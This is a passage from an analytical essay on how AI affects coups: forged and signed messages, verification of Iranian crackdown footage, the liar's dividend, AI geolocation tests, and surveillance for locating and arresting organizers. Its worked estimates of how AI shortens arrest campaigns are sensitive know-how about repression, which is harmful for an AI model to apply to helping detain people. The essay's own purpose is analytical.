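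Each message also needs a date and a serial number. Otherwise soldiers could republish an old, correctly signed message, such as one that ended a drill and sent everyone home. A common type of signature is only 64 bytes long, so three of them fit easily into a Bluetooth message or a QR code on a leaflet. People can check the signatures offline if they have already saved the public keys and a checking program.

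In a self-coup, the government may run the official system that certifies keys and could then replace a speaker's key with its own. Opponents would need to publish their keys somewhere the government doesn't control.

### Records attached by cameras

Signatures can also protect video. The C2PA standard, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others developed, defines a record that travels with a file. A camera that supports it computes a fingerprint of the picture, notes details such as the time and the device, and signs both with a key stored in the camera. Editing software that supports the standard adds a signed entry for each change. Viewing software can then show where the file came from and how it was changed, or warn that someone altered it without leaving a record.

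This would let a broadcaster prove that footage of a leader's call came from its own crew. It wouldn't prove that the scene was real, since someone can point a certified camera at a screen playing a fake. In 2025 Nikon cancelled the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer showed that a double-exposure function could make it sign a picture it hadn't taken.

Social networks often remove the records that show where a video came from. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers it was artificial, and it put the notice where few would look. Most genuine videos have no record either, so viewers can't conclude much from a missing one. A complete record could also expose the person who filmed the call.

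### Forced to speak, or misquoted in custody

None of these methods can show that a leader is speaking freely. An unnamed source told Myanmar Now that on 9 February 2021 two generals asked Suu Kyi to call on strikers to return to work. She refused, and also refused to read out a one-page statement they had written. Other detainees did read statements, which the army broadcast. The speakers' faces and voices were real, and a certified camera would have signed those recordings correctly.

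Later that year the army's supporters circulated a false message in which Suu Kyi condemned armed resistance. Her lawyers denied that she had sent it, but according to The Irrawaddy they could only ask her about it at her weekly court hearing. She asked them whether people believed it.

Leaders can prepare for both forced and forged statements by announcing in advance that if soldiers detain them, everyone should ignore whatever they appear to say afterwards. This requires no technology, but people would also have reason to ignore a real message smuggled out through a lawyer.

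A valid signature can also help prosecutors prove who issued a call to resist. The junta convicted Suu Kyi of incitement over Facebook posts that her party published after her arrest, when the junta had already taken her devices. The lack of proof that she was behind the posts didn't protect her, but a less famous official might hesitate to attach a signature that ties him to a call for resistance.

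Most people won't check digital signatures themselves. A few journalists, union officers and engineers can check for them and announce the result, which creates common knowledge better than thousands of private checks would. But people then have to trust a broadcaster again, and during an internet shutdown that broadcaster has to reach them by radio or satellite.

### Whom forgery helps

Forgery probably helps those seizing power more than it helps the resistance, because they benefit even if people only hesitate to resist. A false message that a march is off, or that the leader has accepted a deal, only has to keep people at home for a few hours, which may give soldiers enough time to secure the capital. A forged call to resist has to persuade people to do something dangerous and keep them convinced after they arrive.

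Opponents could also forge evidence, such as a video of a general changing sides, and Singh's "making a fact" suggests this might work. But a general who is free and has access to the army's own radios can deny it in minutes, as Zelensky did. Opponents also depend more on being believed than the plotters do, since an exposed forgery would give people a reason to doubt their next genuine appeal.

A fake surrender helps consolidators less when the leader is free and able to reply, because it draws attention to the reply. It helps them more after the leader's arrest or during a communications shutdown. There seems to be no documented coup in which a cloned voice or face decided the first night. Consolidators who hold the leader and the television station can already broadcast their own version of events, so they may see little need to fake a statement from the leader.

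## Does AI make abuses easier to prove or easier to deny?

During a seizure of power, a video of soldiers firing on protesters can bring more people out to protest or make other soldiers hesitate, but only if viewers believe it. Journalists and human rights groups try to establish what happened from public material such as videos, satellite images and social media posts, which is called open-source investigation. AI speeds up parts of this work, but it also makes it easier for anyone accused of an abuse to claim that the video is AI-generated.

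### From a mortuary photograph to a court file

In January 2026 Iranian security forces shot protesters across the country, and most of the killing took place on the nights of 8 and 9 January. BBC Verify, the BBC's team for checking footage, later obtained 392 photographs of bodies in a mortuary in south Tehran. Shayan Sardarizadeh, a journalist on the team, explains its methods in *How BBC Experts Confirmed Hundreds Killed in Iran's Protest Crackdown* (2026), an interview published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network.

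When investigators have plenty of material, software can search posts in several languages, transcribe speech and pick out clips with gunfire far faster than a person can. During Iran's internet shutdown, they had very little. Some people got online for half an hour or an hour at a time and sent out what they could. Alimardani (2026), in *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic*, reports that guards at checkpoints searched phones and arrested people who had protest footage on them. Some of her contacts photographed only the blood on the pavement because they couldn't risk holding up a phone. Sources also have to trust the journalist. Sardarizadeh would not say how the mortuary photographs reached his team, because that could put someone in serious danger.

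The investigators then remove duplicates. The 392 photographs showed 326 people, because relatives trying to identify a badly injured body had often photographed it from several angles. A program can find exact copies in seconds and group similar faces, but a wounded face can look very different from each side. If the program treats two people as one, the count misses a victim, and if it counts one person twice, the government can use the mistake to attack the whole total. Someone therefore has to look at every doubtful pair, and Sardarizadeh's team limited how long anyone spent doing so.

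Investigators work out where a photograph was taken by comparing it with images whose location they already know. One photograph from Kahrizak, the forensic centre south of Tehran, shows a young woman mourning in a courtyard. France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre of protesters* (2026) matched the brown-and-beige wall behind her to two videos France 24 had already verified, and a white building in the background to a satellite image. The matches placed her in front of a large building with a red roof. AI can help find possible locations, but a person has to check the match.

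Shadows can show the time of day. In Tehran on 9 January, a lamp post casts a shadow twice as long as its height at about 10:20 and again at about 14:00, and the shadow's direction shows which time it is. A program can calculate this instantly. But the sun follows almost the same path in early December, so shadows alone can't establish which date it was, and the method doesn't work at night. The BBC relied instead on slips of paper dated 9 January on many of the bodies. About 28 slips had legible names, and by publication the team had matched five of these to names of the dead on social media.

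Investigators identify the unit responsible from uniforms, badges, vehicle numbers and weapons. After Myanmar's coup, Amnesty International examined more than 50 videos of the crackdown, and on 11 March 2021 it named several army divisions that had taken part. Eleven days later the United States imposed sanctions on two of them, though officials may have relied on other evidence. Software could now search thousands of clips for a particular shoulder patch. But soldiers borrow vehicles and remove badges, and face-matching software can wrongly identify an innocent person, so people who know the army have to check the results.

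Courts also want to know that nobody has changed a file. To show this, an archivist keeps the original, computes a checksum and records who has handled it. These steps don't need AI, but a model can index thousands of hours of footage so that lawyers can find every clip showing the same truck. A witness may still have to tell a judge where the file came from, which is often unclear. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Inside Kahrizak* reports that the activist Vahid Online, who published some of the first morgue videos, got them from someone who had received them from a friend. Automated systems can also destroy evidence. In 2017 YouTube's system for removing extremist content deleted thousands of videos that Syrians had uploaded to document their war.

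### Can a model find the place?

Researchers have tested AI most on identifying where photographs were taken. In 2023 the investigative group Bellingcat gave the chatbots Bing and Bard photographs, along with the city and date of each. GIJN reported that neither could find the exact spot without a lot of help. Two years later Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, said the models had improved dramatically. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), he compared the change to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one. The work goes faster, but investigators still have to check the results.

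Bellingcat ran a larger trial in June 2025, using 25 of its staff's holiday photographs from every continent. Some showed no road signs or landmarks. Across 500 tests, OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best, and Google Lens, an ordinary image search tool, beat most of the other models. In August, Bellingcat tested 24 models on the 20 photographs it had not yet published, scoring each answer from 0 to 10. Google's AI Mode did best, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*.

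GPT-5, which OpenAI had just released, did clearly worse than o4-mini-high. One photograph showed a hotel on the beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Many older models had recognized the country but chose Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel. Two versions of GPT-5 chose a beach in France, and only AI Mode named Noordwijk. Most of the models gave a made-up answer at least once. OpenAI had also withdrawn o4-mini-high, the best tool in June, so investigators lost it within two months.

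Twenty photographs are too few to rank 24 models reliably, and holiday pictures are easier to work with than shaky footage of a dark street. Companies have released much stronger models since, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of the trial with them. Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues also point out in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation* that researchers rarely test models on images that appear in no public dataset. A model may recognize a place only because its training data included pictures of it.

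A model can also be much better than people at locating a photo and still not be precise enough for a court. On a set of 1,602 Google Street View images, the best of eight older models had a median error of 183 km, compared with more than 3,600 km for people. An answer 183 km out may give an investigator the right region, but not the street, which a court needs.

Even an unreliable model can save time if a person checks its suggestions. Suppose a video could come from any of 30 squares, and comparing each with satellite images takes ten minutes. Checking them in random order takes 155 minutes on average. If a model suggests three squares to check first and the right one is among them 60 percent of the time, the average falls to 80 minutes. But a tired investigator might accept one of the three because the model's answer was worded confidently.

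### How long the findings took

The first video from Kahrizak appeared on Saturday 10 January 2026. The news agency AFP confirmed the location the next day, according to Euronews' *Video of bodies outside Tehran morgue raises alarm about Iran crackdown* (2026), so people had a verified video two or three days after the killings. Other clips took longer to get out. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Iran crackdown* (2026) verified three clips that showed at least 40 bodies, and some of these clips had surfaced four days after the date in their captions.

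Counting the dead took even longer. On 18 January state television broadcast "An Autopsy of a Lie", a report from the morgue that tried to explain the serial numbers on the body bags. Two days later ASL19's *Factnameh Confirms At Least 950 Bodies in Just Two Days* (2026) gave a minimum count for that morgue alone, eleven days after the second night of killing.

Exposing a fake can also take days. When Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran on 23 June 2025, a video that looked like surveillance footage of the blast was online within an hour. The BBC and Sky News shared it (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). On 27 June DW's *Fact check* (2025) concluded that AI had probably generated it.

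Faster tools could have shortened some of these delays. But in Iran much of the time passed before investigators had anything to check, because people couldn't get the footage out.

### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" in a paper they drafted in 2018 and published in 2019. It is the benefit wrongdoers get from convincing fakes, which make it easier to dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Chesney and Citron argued that this benefit grows as the public learns about deepfakes. The warning that prepared Ukrainians for the fake video of Zelensky surrendering may therefore also have made them more likely to doubt real videos. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes calling real evidence fake as a standard feature of modern war.

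*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling real scandals fake, using five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned about a real incident in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insulting or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to watch a video of the remarks or read a transcript. Some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others read a false reply, written by the researchers, claiming that the story or video was fake. One version of the reply stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed the politician's opponents.

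Both replies raised support for the politician among people who had read the transcript, by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. In the first experiment, about 44 percent of those who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read one. The replies mostly failed among people who had watched the video. Only the reply blaming opponents raised support in this group, by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022, just after the midterm elections. It had no clear effect on viewers in February 2021. By the later date more people had heard of deepfakes, and the elections may have hardened party loyalties.

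Claiming that a story was fake worked better than apologizing or staying silent, and at least as well as simply denying it. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the denial itself, which politicians could make long before deepfakes. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that a fact-check could eliminate the benefit.

The difference between text and video matters during an internet shutdown, when people elsewhere hear about a massacre mainly through phone calls, rumours and written reports. In the experiments, this kind of evidence was easier to deny, so a government that shuts down the internet makes its denials more believable.

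Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find an effect with video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words and allegedly drunk. Participants then read either a claim that the video was a deepfake or an apology. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they lied, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologized. People who read the lie were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

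But an apology confirms that the politician was drunk, so it is a poor baseline. The researchers estimate that only about a sixth of the gap arose because people doubted the video. If a junta accused of shooting protesters doesn't lie, it is more likely to stay silent than to apologize, and only Schiff and colleagues compared a lie with silence. Their latest data come from 2022, before anyone with a phone could make a realistic video from a sentence of text. People are probably more willing to doubt video now, but nobody has measured by how much.

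These experiments also concern embarrassing remarks by politicians in a democracy. A police officer whose colleagues have killed someone has stronger reasons to believe a denial, because accepting the video would mean admitting that his side did it. People who heard the shooting themselves have much less reason to believe the denial.

### Real deaths, altered pictures

In the weeks after Iran's January killings, genuine footage circulated alongside fakes and retouched copies. One widely shared picture of hundreds of bodies in a Tehran morgue turned out to be AI-generated. France 24 found that supporters of the government then used it to cast doubt on a genuine photograph of a woman mourning at Kahrizak. Global Voices' *Iran's internet blackout as media event* (2026) describes people who called verified videos fake, old or AI-generated, and demanded impossible proof of each killing while accepting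 official denials without question.

Both camps spread fakes. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, identified seven AI-generated videos of the protests, some supporting the protesters and some the government. They had at least 3.5 million views, according to The National's *Fake AI videos of Iran protests fill void left by internet shutdown* (2026). Sardarizadeh said old videos and footage from other countries were the main problem. DW's *Fact check* (2026) reported both kinds. Baig and Kietzmann (2026) explain in *Fact check* that altered pictures also reached professional newsrooms, including DW's own, through the photo agency SalamPix.

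Some people damaged genuine evidence by trying to make it more dramatic. On 31 December a BBC Persian journalist shared a video of protesters in Hamadan standing in front of a water cannon. Someone altered a still from the video to show police spraying two protesters directly, and the Israeli foreign ministry's Persian account posted it. Misbar's *Altered and Misleading Footage Circulating From Iranian Protests* (2026) lists signs of manipulation, such as hands that merge with bodies and gibberish on police vests. The protesters really had stood in front of the water cannon, but anyone who noticed the gibberish had a reason to doubt that they had.

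A more damaging case came in April 2026, when President Donald Trump shared a post with a collage of eight women, claiming that Iran was preparing to hang them, and asked Iran not to harm them. Alimardani writes that the photographs were genuine, and that the names belonged to people who had been arrested or had disappeared since the protests. Someone had smoothed the faces with AI until they looked artificial. Only one of the women, Bita Hemmati, had a confirmed death sentence. Iran's judiciary called the post "fake news" and could correctly point out errors in it, which drew attention away from Hemmati's sentence and from the teenagers in detention.

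In January social media users also questioned an Iranian state media video of a rally supporting the government, according to Iran International's *Iran state media rally video draws online doubts* (2026). But general distrust, like forged appeals, probably hurts protesters more than the government, because protesters need people to come out.

### What a flagged video means

Many people now run disputed clips through software that estimates whether AI made them. Suppose investigators have 1,000 clips from a crackdown, 20 of them fake, and a detector that catches 90 percent of fakes but wrongly flags 10 percent of genuine clips. These rates are invented, but they would sound fairly good.

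| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake clips | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Genuine clips | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| All clips | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Of the 116 flagged clips, 98 (84 percent) are genuine. The detector classifies 90 percent of all the clips correctly, yet most of its flags are wrong because genuine clips far outnumber fake ones. If *f* is the share of clips that are fake, the chance that a flagged clip is fake is 0.9*f* / (0.9*f* + 0.1(1 − *f*)). This chance reaches one half only when a tenth of all clips are fake.

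Only two of the 884 clips that pass are fake, so a pass is much more informative than a flag. Investigators can therefore use such a detector to decide which clips to check first, but a flag doesn't justify rejecting a clip. But a government spokesman could truthfully say that independent software had flagged 116 videos of the protests as fake.

Running the flagged clips through a second detector with the same error rates would leave about 16 fakes and 10 genuine clips flagged, but only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. Their mistakes may be related, because phones and editing programs now routinely use AI to sharpen pictures, and a genuine photograph retouched this way could mislead both.

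Some people also invent technical evidence that real photographs are fake. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) examines the photographs that Erfan Kouchari took after an air strike on a square in Tehran on 1 March 2026. An X user posted "heatmaps" of the pictures, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, to claim that they were very likely AI-generated. Two specialists thought the heatmaps didn't look like real ones. A second photographer had taken pictures of the same scene seconds later from another position, which was far better evidence than any heatmap. Another account analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including its buttons, and declared the New York Times photograph in it a fabrication, in a thread that had more than 600,000 views.

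The Times photograph showed crowds after the announcement of Iran's new supreme leader, and Kouchari worked for a state-affiliated agency. People who distrusted the government were therefore ready to believe the pictures were fake. Opponents of a regime can dismiss genuine evidence as easily as its supporters can.

Chatbots also make mistakes when people use them to check footage. During the war that began on 28 February 2026, many people asked Grok, the assistant built into X, whether footage was real. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* (2026) found that Grok gave wrong places and dates, confused genuine footage with AI-generated material, and gave different answers depending on the language of the question. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* reports that Grok also flagged videos of the Israeli prime minister as deepfakes, which fuelled rumours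 about where he was.

There is less evidence about the January footage. The news site The New Region reported that Grok said state television had used a green screen to manipulate an aerial shot of a Tehran gathering after the protests. There seems to be no documented case of a chatbot calling a video of the January killings fake, though many people will have privately asked one whether such a video was real.

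### Hours on the street, years in court

Footage can spread long before anyone verifies it. Protests began in Tehran on Sunday 28 December 2025. By Tuesday a video of one person sitting in the road in front of police motorbikes had gone viral, according to The New Arab's *Video of protester defying police in Iran goes viral* (2025). Its view count doesn't show how many people it led to join a protest, or whether any police officer hesitated.

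On the first night of a coup, even AFP's one-day check would probably come too late. Opponents can instead make their footage harder to deny by agreeing that several people will film any confrontation from separate positions. In Seoul in 2024, many people and television crews filmed the soldiers at the Assembly live and from different sides, so calling one video fake would have achieved little. Records that cameras attach to their files could also help, but few phones and platforms preserve them.

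AI may speed up the investigation of an abuse without speeding up the trial. In July 2018 a video appeared online of soldiers in Cameroon shooting two women and two small children. The government called it fake news. BBC Africa Eye, the BBC's African investigative team, matched a mountain ridge in the background with satellite images, and used buildings and shadows to date the killings to the spring of 2015. It published its findings in September 2018, and two years later a military court sentenced four soldiers to ten years in prison. AI might have cut the two months of investigation to weeks, but it could not have shortened the three years before the video came out, and it probably would not have shortened the two years between the findings and the verdict.

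The prospect of a trial can still affect what happens on the first night. An officer who knows that people are filming and that archives will keep the files has a reason to stall when ordered to shoot. If he has already been filmed obeying such an order, he has a reason to keep his side in power, because losing could send him to prison.

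## How much faster does AI make the side seizing power?

In the first days and weeks after a seizure of power, the new rulers have to find, silence and detain the people who might organize resistance, and fill public channels with their own account of events. AI greatly speeds up finding people, and speeds up reading and writing almost as much. It speeds up arrests less, because they still require officers, vehicles, cells and officials who cooperate. Nearly all the evidence comes from governments that had been in power for years, so it needs some adjusting before it applies to people who have just taken power.

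### Fourteen names without locations

Yoon's attempt to arrest 14 people in Seoul in 2024 failed partly because two senior officials refused to help locate them. Locating targets is the step that AI shortens most. Officers with AI and direct access to the city's cameras and phone records could have searched for the 14 themselves. That would have saved time, and the plotters would no longer have needed the two officials, who were able to refuse.

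Suppose consolidators want to detain 300 organizers in a capital. An analyst needs two hours per person to work out whether they matter, where they live and where they probably are tonight. Software cuts this to ten minutes, most of which the analyst spends checking the results. The consolidators have 20 analysts and 50 arrest teams, and each arrest takes a team three hours, including the drive and the handover. If the teams wait for the full list, the times are as follows.

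| | Finishing the list | Making the arrests | Total after the first illegal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 30 hours | 18 hours | 48 hours |
| Analysts with AI | 2.5 hours | 18 hours | 20.5 hours |
| List ready beforehand | 0 | 18 hours | 18 hours |

AI saves more than a day if the plotters start without a list of people to arrest. It saves very little time on the night if they would have drawn up the list beforehand anyway, as Myanmar's army presumably did before soldiers came for Suu Kyi at 4 a.m. AI helps careful plotters earlier, because a few people with a language model can prepare the list without asking police analysts, any of whom might leak the plan. It helps again after the first arrests, when some targets have left home and people who weren't on the list start to lead.

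The main way to cut the 18 hours is to send out more teams. A hundred teams would need nine hours, but each extra team adds officers who might drive slowly or stop for noodles, as some of Yoon's soldiers did.

### Stops in the Moscow metro

Arrests made after facial recognition are well documented in Russia. The software turns a face into a string of numbers, compares it with the numbers for photographs in a database, and alerts an officer if it finds a close enough match. In January 2021 police in the Moscow metro detained Georgy Malets, a 30-year-old photo blogger, on his way to a rally against the government. They told him that a "Face-ID" camera system had identified him, according to Reuters' *Face control* (2021).

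Russian police also detain people after a protest has ended. The rights group OVD-Info counted 219 such cases in 2018, usually one or two people per event, and the practice became common in 2020. OVD-Info's *How Russian state uses cameras against protesters* describes a later rally that the authorities seemed to have decided to leave alone. A few days afterwards, police visits, detentions and trials began. This approach spares officers a confrontation with a crowd, but because the crowd has already gathered, it would come too late on the first night of a coup. It could still shrink marches in the second week.

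In 2022 Russian police turned to detaining people who might protest. Reuters' graphic *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022*, based on OVD-Info's data, shows at least 141 such detentions. Of these, 37 took place on Victory Day, 9 May, and 43 on Russia's national day, 12 June. OVD-Info says police did this on "dangerous" days whether or not anyone had planned a protest. Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters* reports that Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro, and that officers had indicated to all but one that biometrics had identified them.

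These stops shorten the arrest as well as the search. The target comes to officers who are already at the station, so nobody has to drive to his flat and risk finding that he's not at home. But the method works only on people who take the metro, and only at stations where officers are waiting.

The authorities can also quickly point the system at a new group. In October 2025, police in the metro detained a 19-year-old who was contesting his conscription and took him to a conscription centre where officers were reportedly holding about 20 others, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025). The account comes from the head of a rights group that represents him. He said enlistment offices flag the personal data of men who go to court, so the cameras once used to find protesters are now used to find these men too. People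 seizing power who took over such a system would only need to load a different list and keep its few operators working.

Nobody knows how many protests these detentions prevented. OVD-Info's *Repression in Russia in 2025* (2026) reports that arrests at protests fell to a third of the 2024 level, but the group does not interpret this as an easing of repression. The average sentence had risen from six years to eight since 2021, and courts convicted three times as many people in political cases as before the war. Russians deciding whether to protest therefore have to fear long sentences as well as being identified by cameras.

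### 2,873 matches in Delhi

During the student protests in Delhi in July 2026, police placed four facial recognition units at the entrances and exits of the protest site. The units compared faces with the police database and alerted officers to matches, according to ETV Bharat's *CJP Protest* (2026). Police said they were looking for wanted criminals who might infiltrate the crowd and had no interest in ordinary protesters. Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* reports that police identified 2,873 people with criminal records in a week.

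The Indian Express's *At least 25 murder, rape accused whom Delhi Police software caught* examined 205 people on the list who faced the most serious charges and found that 25 of them were in Delhi's prisons when the software placed them in the crowd. At least 12 percent of these matches were therefore wrong, and the true share is probably higher, because prison records can't reveal a false match to someone who was free but elsewhere. If a quarter of the people in the database with such charges were in prison that week, and false matches fell on them at random, 25 matches to prisoners would imply about 100 false matches, nearly half of the 205.

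The police had set a fairly low bar for facial recognition matches. The Indian Express' *Why facial recognition is a hit — and miss* reports that in 2022 they told an applicant for public records that they counted a match as positive at 80 percent. It adds that such a result does not prove identity. Lighting, camera angle and masks make errors more common.

Consolidators might not care much about arresting the wrong people, but they would care about wasting their teams' time. If half the names are wrong, the 50 teams in the example above need 36 hours to detain 300 real organizers. Checking the matches first also takes time. Weeks after the protest, Delhi's police told The Indian Express that verification was still pending. If officers worked in pairs and each pair spent three hours per person, a hundred officers would need about three weeks to check all 2,873 people.

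The surveillance did not obviously keep protesters away. On 23 July, Tech Policy Press described the movement as rapidly becoming national, but warned that the lasting damage might come in the following months, when police could use the data against selected protesters. Earlier investigations had found that the police database included a category of "rabble-rousers and miscreants", with pictures taken at previous demonstrations.

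Police can also frighten people without arresting them. A former student leader alleges in a petition that officers filmed protesters constantly from a permanent tower, even while they ate and rested, and threatened to send the pictures to their parents and colleges, according to The News Minute's *Explained*. The government's lawyer called the petition "luxury litigation". If the allegation is true, the threat required no cells and very little police time. Small changes in fear can have large effects. If the cameras made everyone in Granovetter's first crowd slightly more cautious, raising the thresholds from 0–99 to 1–100, nobody would break the first window.

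India's courts still had some say over this. The Supreme Court threw out the police cases over the students' protests but let the government proceed against the 2,873. It has also agreed to examine the surveillance of later protests at the same site, according to Ananthakrishnan's *Can police use facial recognition on protesters?*. People seizing power would probably ignore such a court or close it.

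### What Chinese police bought, and when

The strongest statistical evidence on whether facial recognition reduces unrest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, using news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and the records of almost three million government contracts.

Police buy more facial recognition software where there is more unrest, so simply comparing prefectures that have more of it with those that have less would mislead. The researchers therefore used the weather, which the police cannot influence. Certain kinds of weather make unrest in a prefecture more likely, especially when people elsewhere in China are protesting on the same day. The researchers tested whether such weather led to less unrest where police had already bought a lot of the software.

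Where past police purchases of facial recognition software were one standard deviation higher, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, it was about half as large. So if bad weather would have brought eight extra incidents, it brought about six, or about four with the cameras. Cameras without the software made no difference. Facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no difference either, which suggests that the result is not only due to some places being richer or better run.

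The margin of error is wide, and for the software alone it runs from almost no effect to a cut of about half. The study counts incidents, not people. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. The study also concerns a government with decades of control over its police, courts and companies.

The timing of the purchases may be the most relevant finding for the period just after a seizure of power. Police bought most of the extra software in the quarter after an outbreak of unrest, because a contract takes time to arrange. Police departments that had bought it hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks. The software therefore saved labour, but it took quarters or years to do so. People who have just taken the capital can't get a new system working within days, so they depend on what the last government installed.

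### Reading everyone's messages

Cameras can identify people once they show up, but organizers usually write something first, and AI helps censors catch it. Chinese censors used to check messages against lists of forbidden words, which users evaded with puns. The word for "harmonization", a euphemism for censorship, sounds like "river crab", so people wrote about river crabs. Companies needed thousands of human moderators to catch this. *AI in an iron grip*, an article in the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, reports that newer models understand context and sarcasm, read upside-down text in pictures and transcribe voice messages, so human moderators now mainly supervise the models and decide the hardest political cases.

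AI could save the side seizing power a lot of time. If a movement has 500 public channels with 200 messages an hour in each, and a person needs five seconds to read a message, it would take about 140 people to keep up. A language model could read all 100,000 messages each hour and pick out the accounts that set times and places. According to The Insider, Belarusian security services already run programs that collect messages, reactions and comments from Telegram and match them with other databases.

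Deleting those messages is harder than reading them. Censorship works well in China because the law makes companies responsible for what users post. New rulers in a country that relies on WhatsApp and TikTok have no such power over those companies, and encryption still protects private WhatsApp messages. They could block the services, but they don't need AI for that.

Such projects can fail even when the government wants them. Russia's security service, the FSB, ordered a system called Pauk ("spider") to read the news, identify activists and forecast protests. The contractor couldn't get it to work, and duty officers went on writing the daily summaries with their older tools. The Insider also reports that technical experts have not confirmed claims that Russia uses AI to filter internet traffic in real time, and that the equipment lacks the computing power to do so. Authorities can still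 analyse recorded traffic more slowly and produce a list of sites to block.

The article gives less evidence of results than of capabilities. It predicts that China will be able to stop protests before people reach the streets, but names no protest that China has stopped this way. It credits facial recognition with helping Turkish authorities identify and detain about 2,000 protesters and journalists, but these people had already taken to the streets after the arrest of Istanbul's mayor.

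### Filling the channels

Consolidators also need people to hear their version of events. A model can write a decree, translate it into every language in the country and answer thousands of hostile comments within minutes. But as with de Gaulle's speech, writing was probably never the slow step. Someone still has to take the television station and get a technician to put the announcement on air.

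Language models could help more by making the opposition look small. If a person opens an app on the first morning and sees hundreds of comments welcoming the new government, he may conclude that few others would join him in the street, even if the comments persuade him of nothing else.

AI-assisted propaganda still takes staff. In February 2026 OpenAI blocked a Chinese user who had tried to use ChatGPT in a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The Insider reports that the operation behind it involved hundreds of employees as well as thousands of bots. The operation was aimed at foreigners and ran for months, so it's a poor guide to how quickly a new junta could set one up. The activist training organization CANVAS says in *Closing the Gap* that AI-driven bots flooded social media with support for Myanmar's army in 2021. That would be the most relevant case, but CANVAS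 gives no source or figures for it.

### A head start, if the systems work

CANVAS argues that states will always have more money, data, computing power and institutional control than their opponents. It says activists often wait a year or more after a technology spreads before they get the training and tools to respond. CANVAS has a reason to stress the gap because it asks donors to pay for such training, but few people would dispute that the state owns the cameras and the police files.

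Consolidators can also prepare in secret and act without public agreement. An opposition has to make its meeting place common knowledge, but consolidators can send a list of addresses to 50 teams and tell nobody else. This advantage is smaller than it seems because the teams, like Singh's officers, also want to know which side will win, which they can't learn from cameras.

How quickly the state's data helps depends on whether its systems are connected. According to The Insider, only about 7 percent of Russia's 15 million video cameras were connected to AI in May 2026. Delhi's latest programme had 2,100 AI cameras working when it opened in February 2026, out of 10,000 planned for its first phase. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems, including the Moscow metro's and a Chinese police platform that combines many databases, and found that fragmented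 systems can also serve repression because nobody is clearly responsible for them. That matters for abuse over years, but on the first night of a seizure, an officer who has to ask three agencies for an address can be refused by someone at each one.

Coups by soldiers and self-coups differ most in how easily the people seizing power can use AI surveillance. Soldiers who arrest the government at night need the camera centre's operators to come to work in the morning, and an operator can stall by claiming to have forgotten a password or by reporting a fault. But the soldiers need far fewer people to cooperate than they would if patrols had to search the city, so they could replace reluctant operators more easily if they had trained people of their own. A sitting leader can avoid most of these problems by spending years connecting cameras, phone records and police files, and explaining each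 purchase as a measure against crime.

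## Does mobilization still work if no soldier has to change sides?

Cameras and software can locate an organizer, but people still have to arrest her and control the streets. Crowds have often helped defeat coups by getting some of those people to stall or refuse. If machines did these jobs, a crowd would have nobody to win over, however quickly it gathered.

### How crowds change what soldiers do

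A soldier guarding an empty gate loses little by obeying. If 5,000 people come to the gate, obeying means pushing them back, beating them or shooting them, and some may be his neighbours. He could also go to prison for it if the coup fails. Refusing is dangerous too, but mainly if the coup succeeds.

Suppose a soldier counts the punishment for refusing as a loss of 10 if the coup succeeds, and a trial for obeying as a loss of 5 if it fails. On an empty street, he gives the coup a 60 percent chance of success. His expected loss is 6 if he refuses (10 × 0.6) and 2 if he obeys (5 × 0.4), so he obeys. A crowd lowers his estimate of the coup's chances to 40 percent and adds a loss of 3 to obeying, because he would have to hurt people. His expected loss is now 4 if he refuses (10 × 0.4) and 6 if he obeys (3 + 5 × 0.6), so he refuses or, more safely, takes his time, as some soldiers did in Seoul.

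Soldiers are also less willing to hurt people who don't threaten them. Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) gives this as one reason nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time between 1900 and 2006, compared with 26 percent for violent ones. Deserting to an armed group is riskier, because the group might kill the deserter. Violence against unarmed people can also turn a government's own supporters against it.

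Stephan and Chenoweth count a defection only when large parts of the security forces stopped obeying orders, which leaves out lone deserters and disobedient civil servants. Defections on that scale occurred in about 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and about 32 percent of the successful violent ones. In a statistical model of 94 nonviolent campaigns, those with defections were 46 times more likely to succeed.

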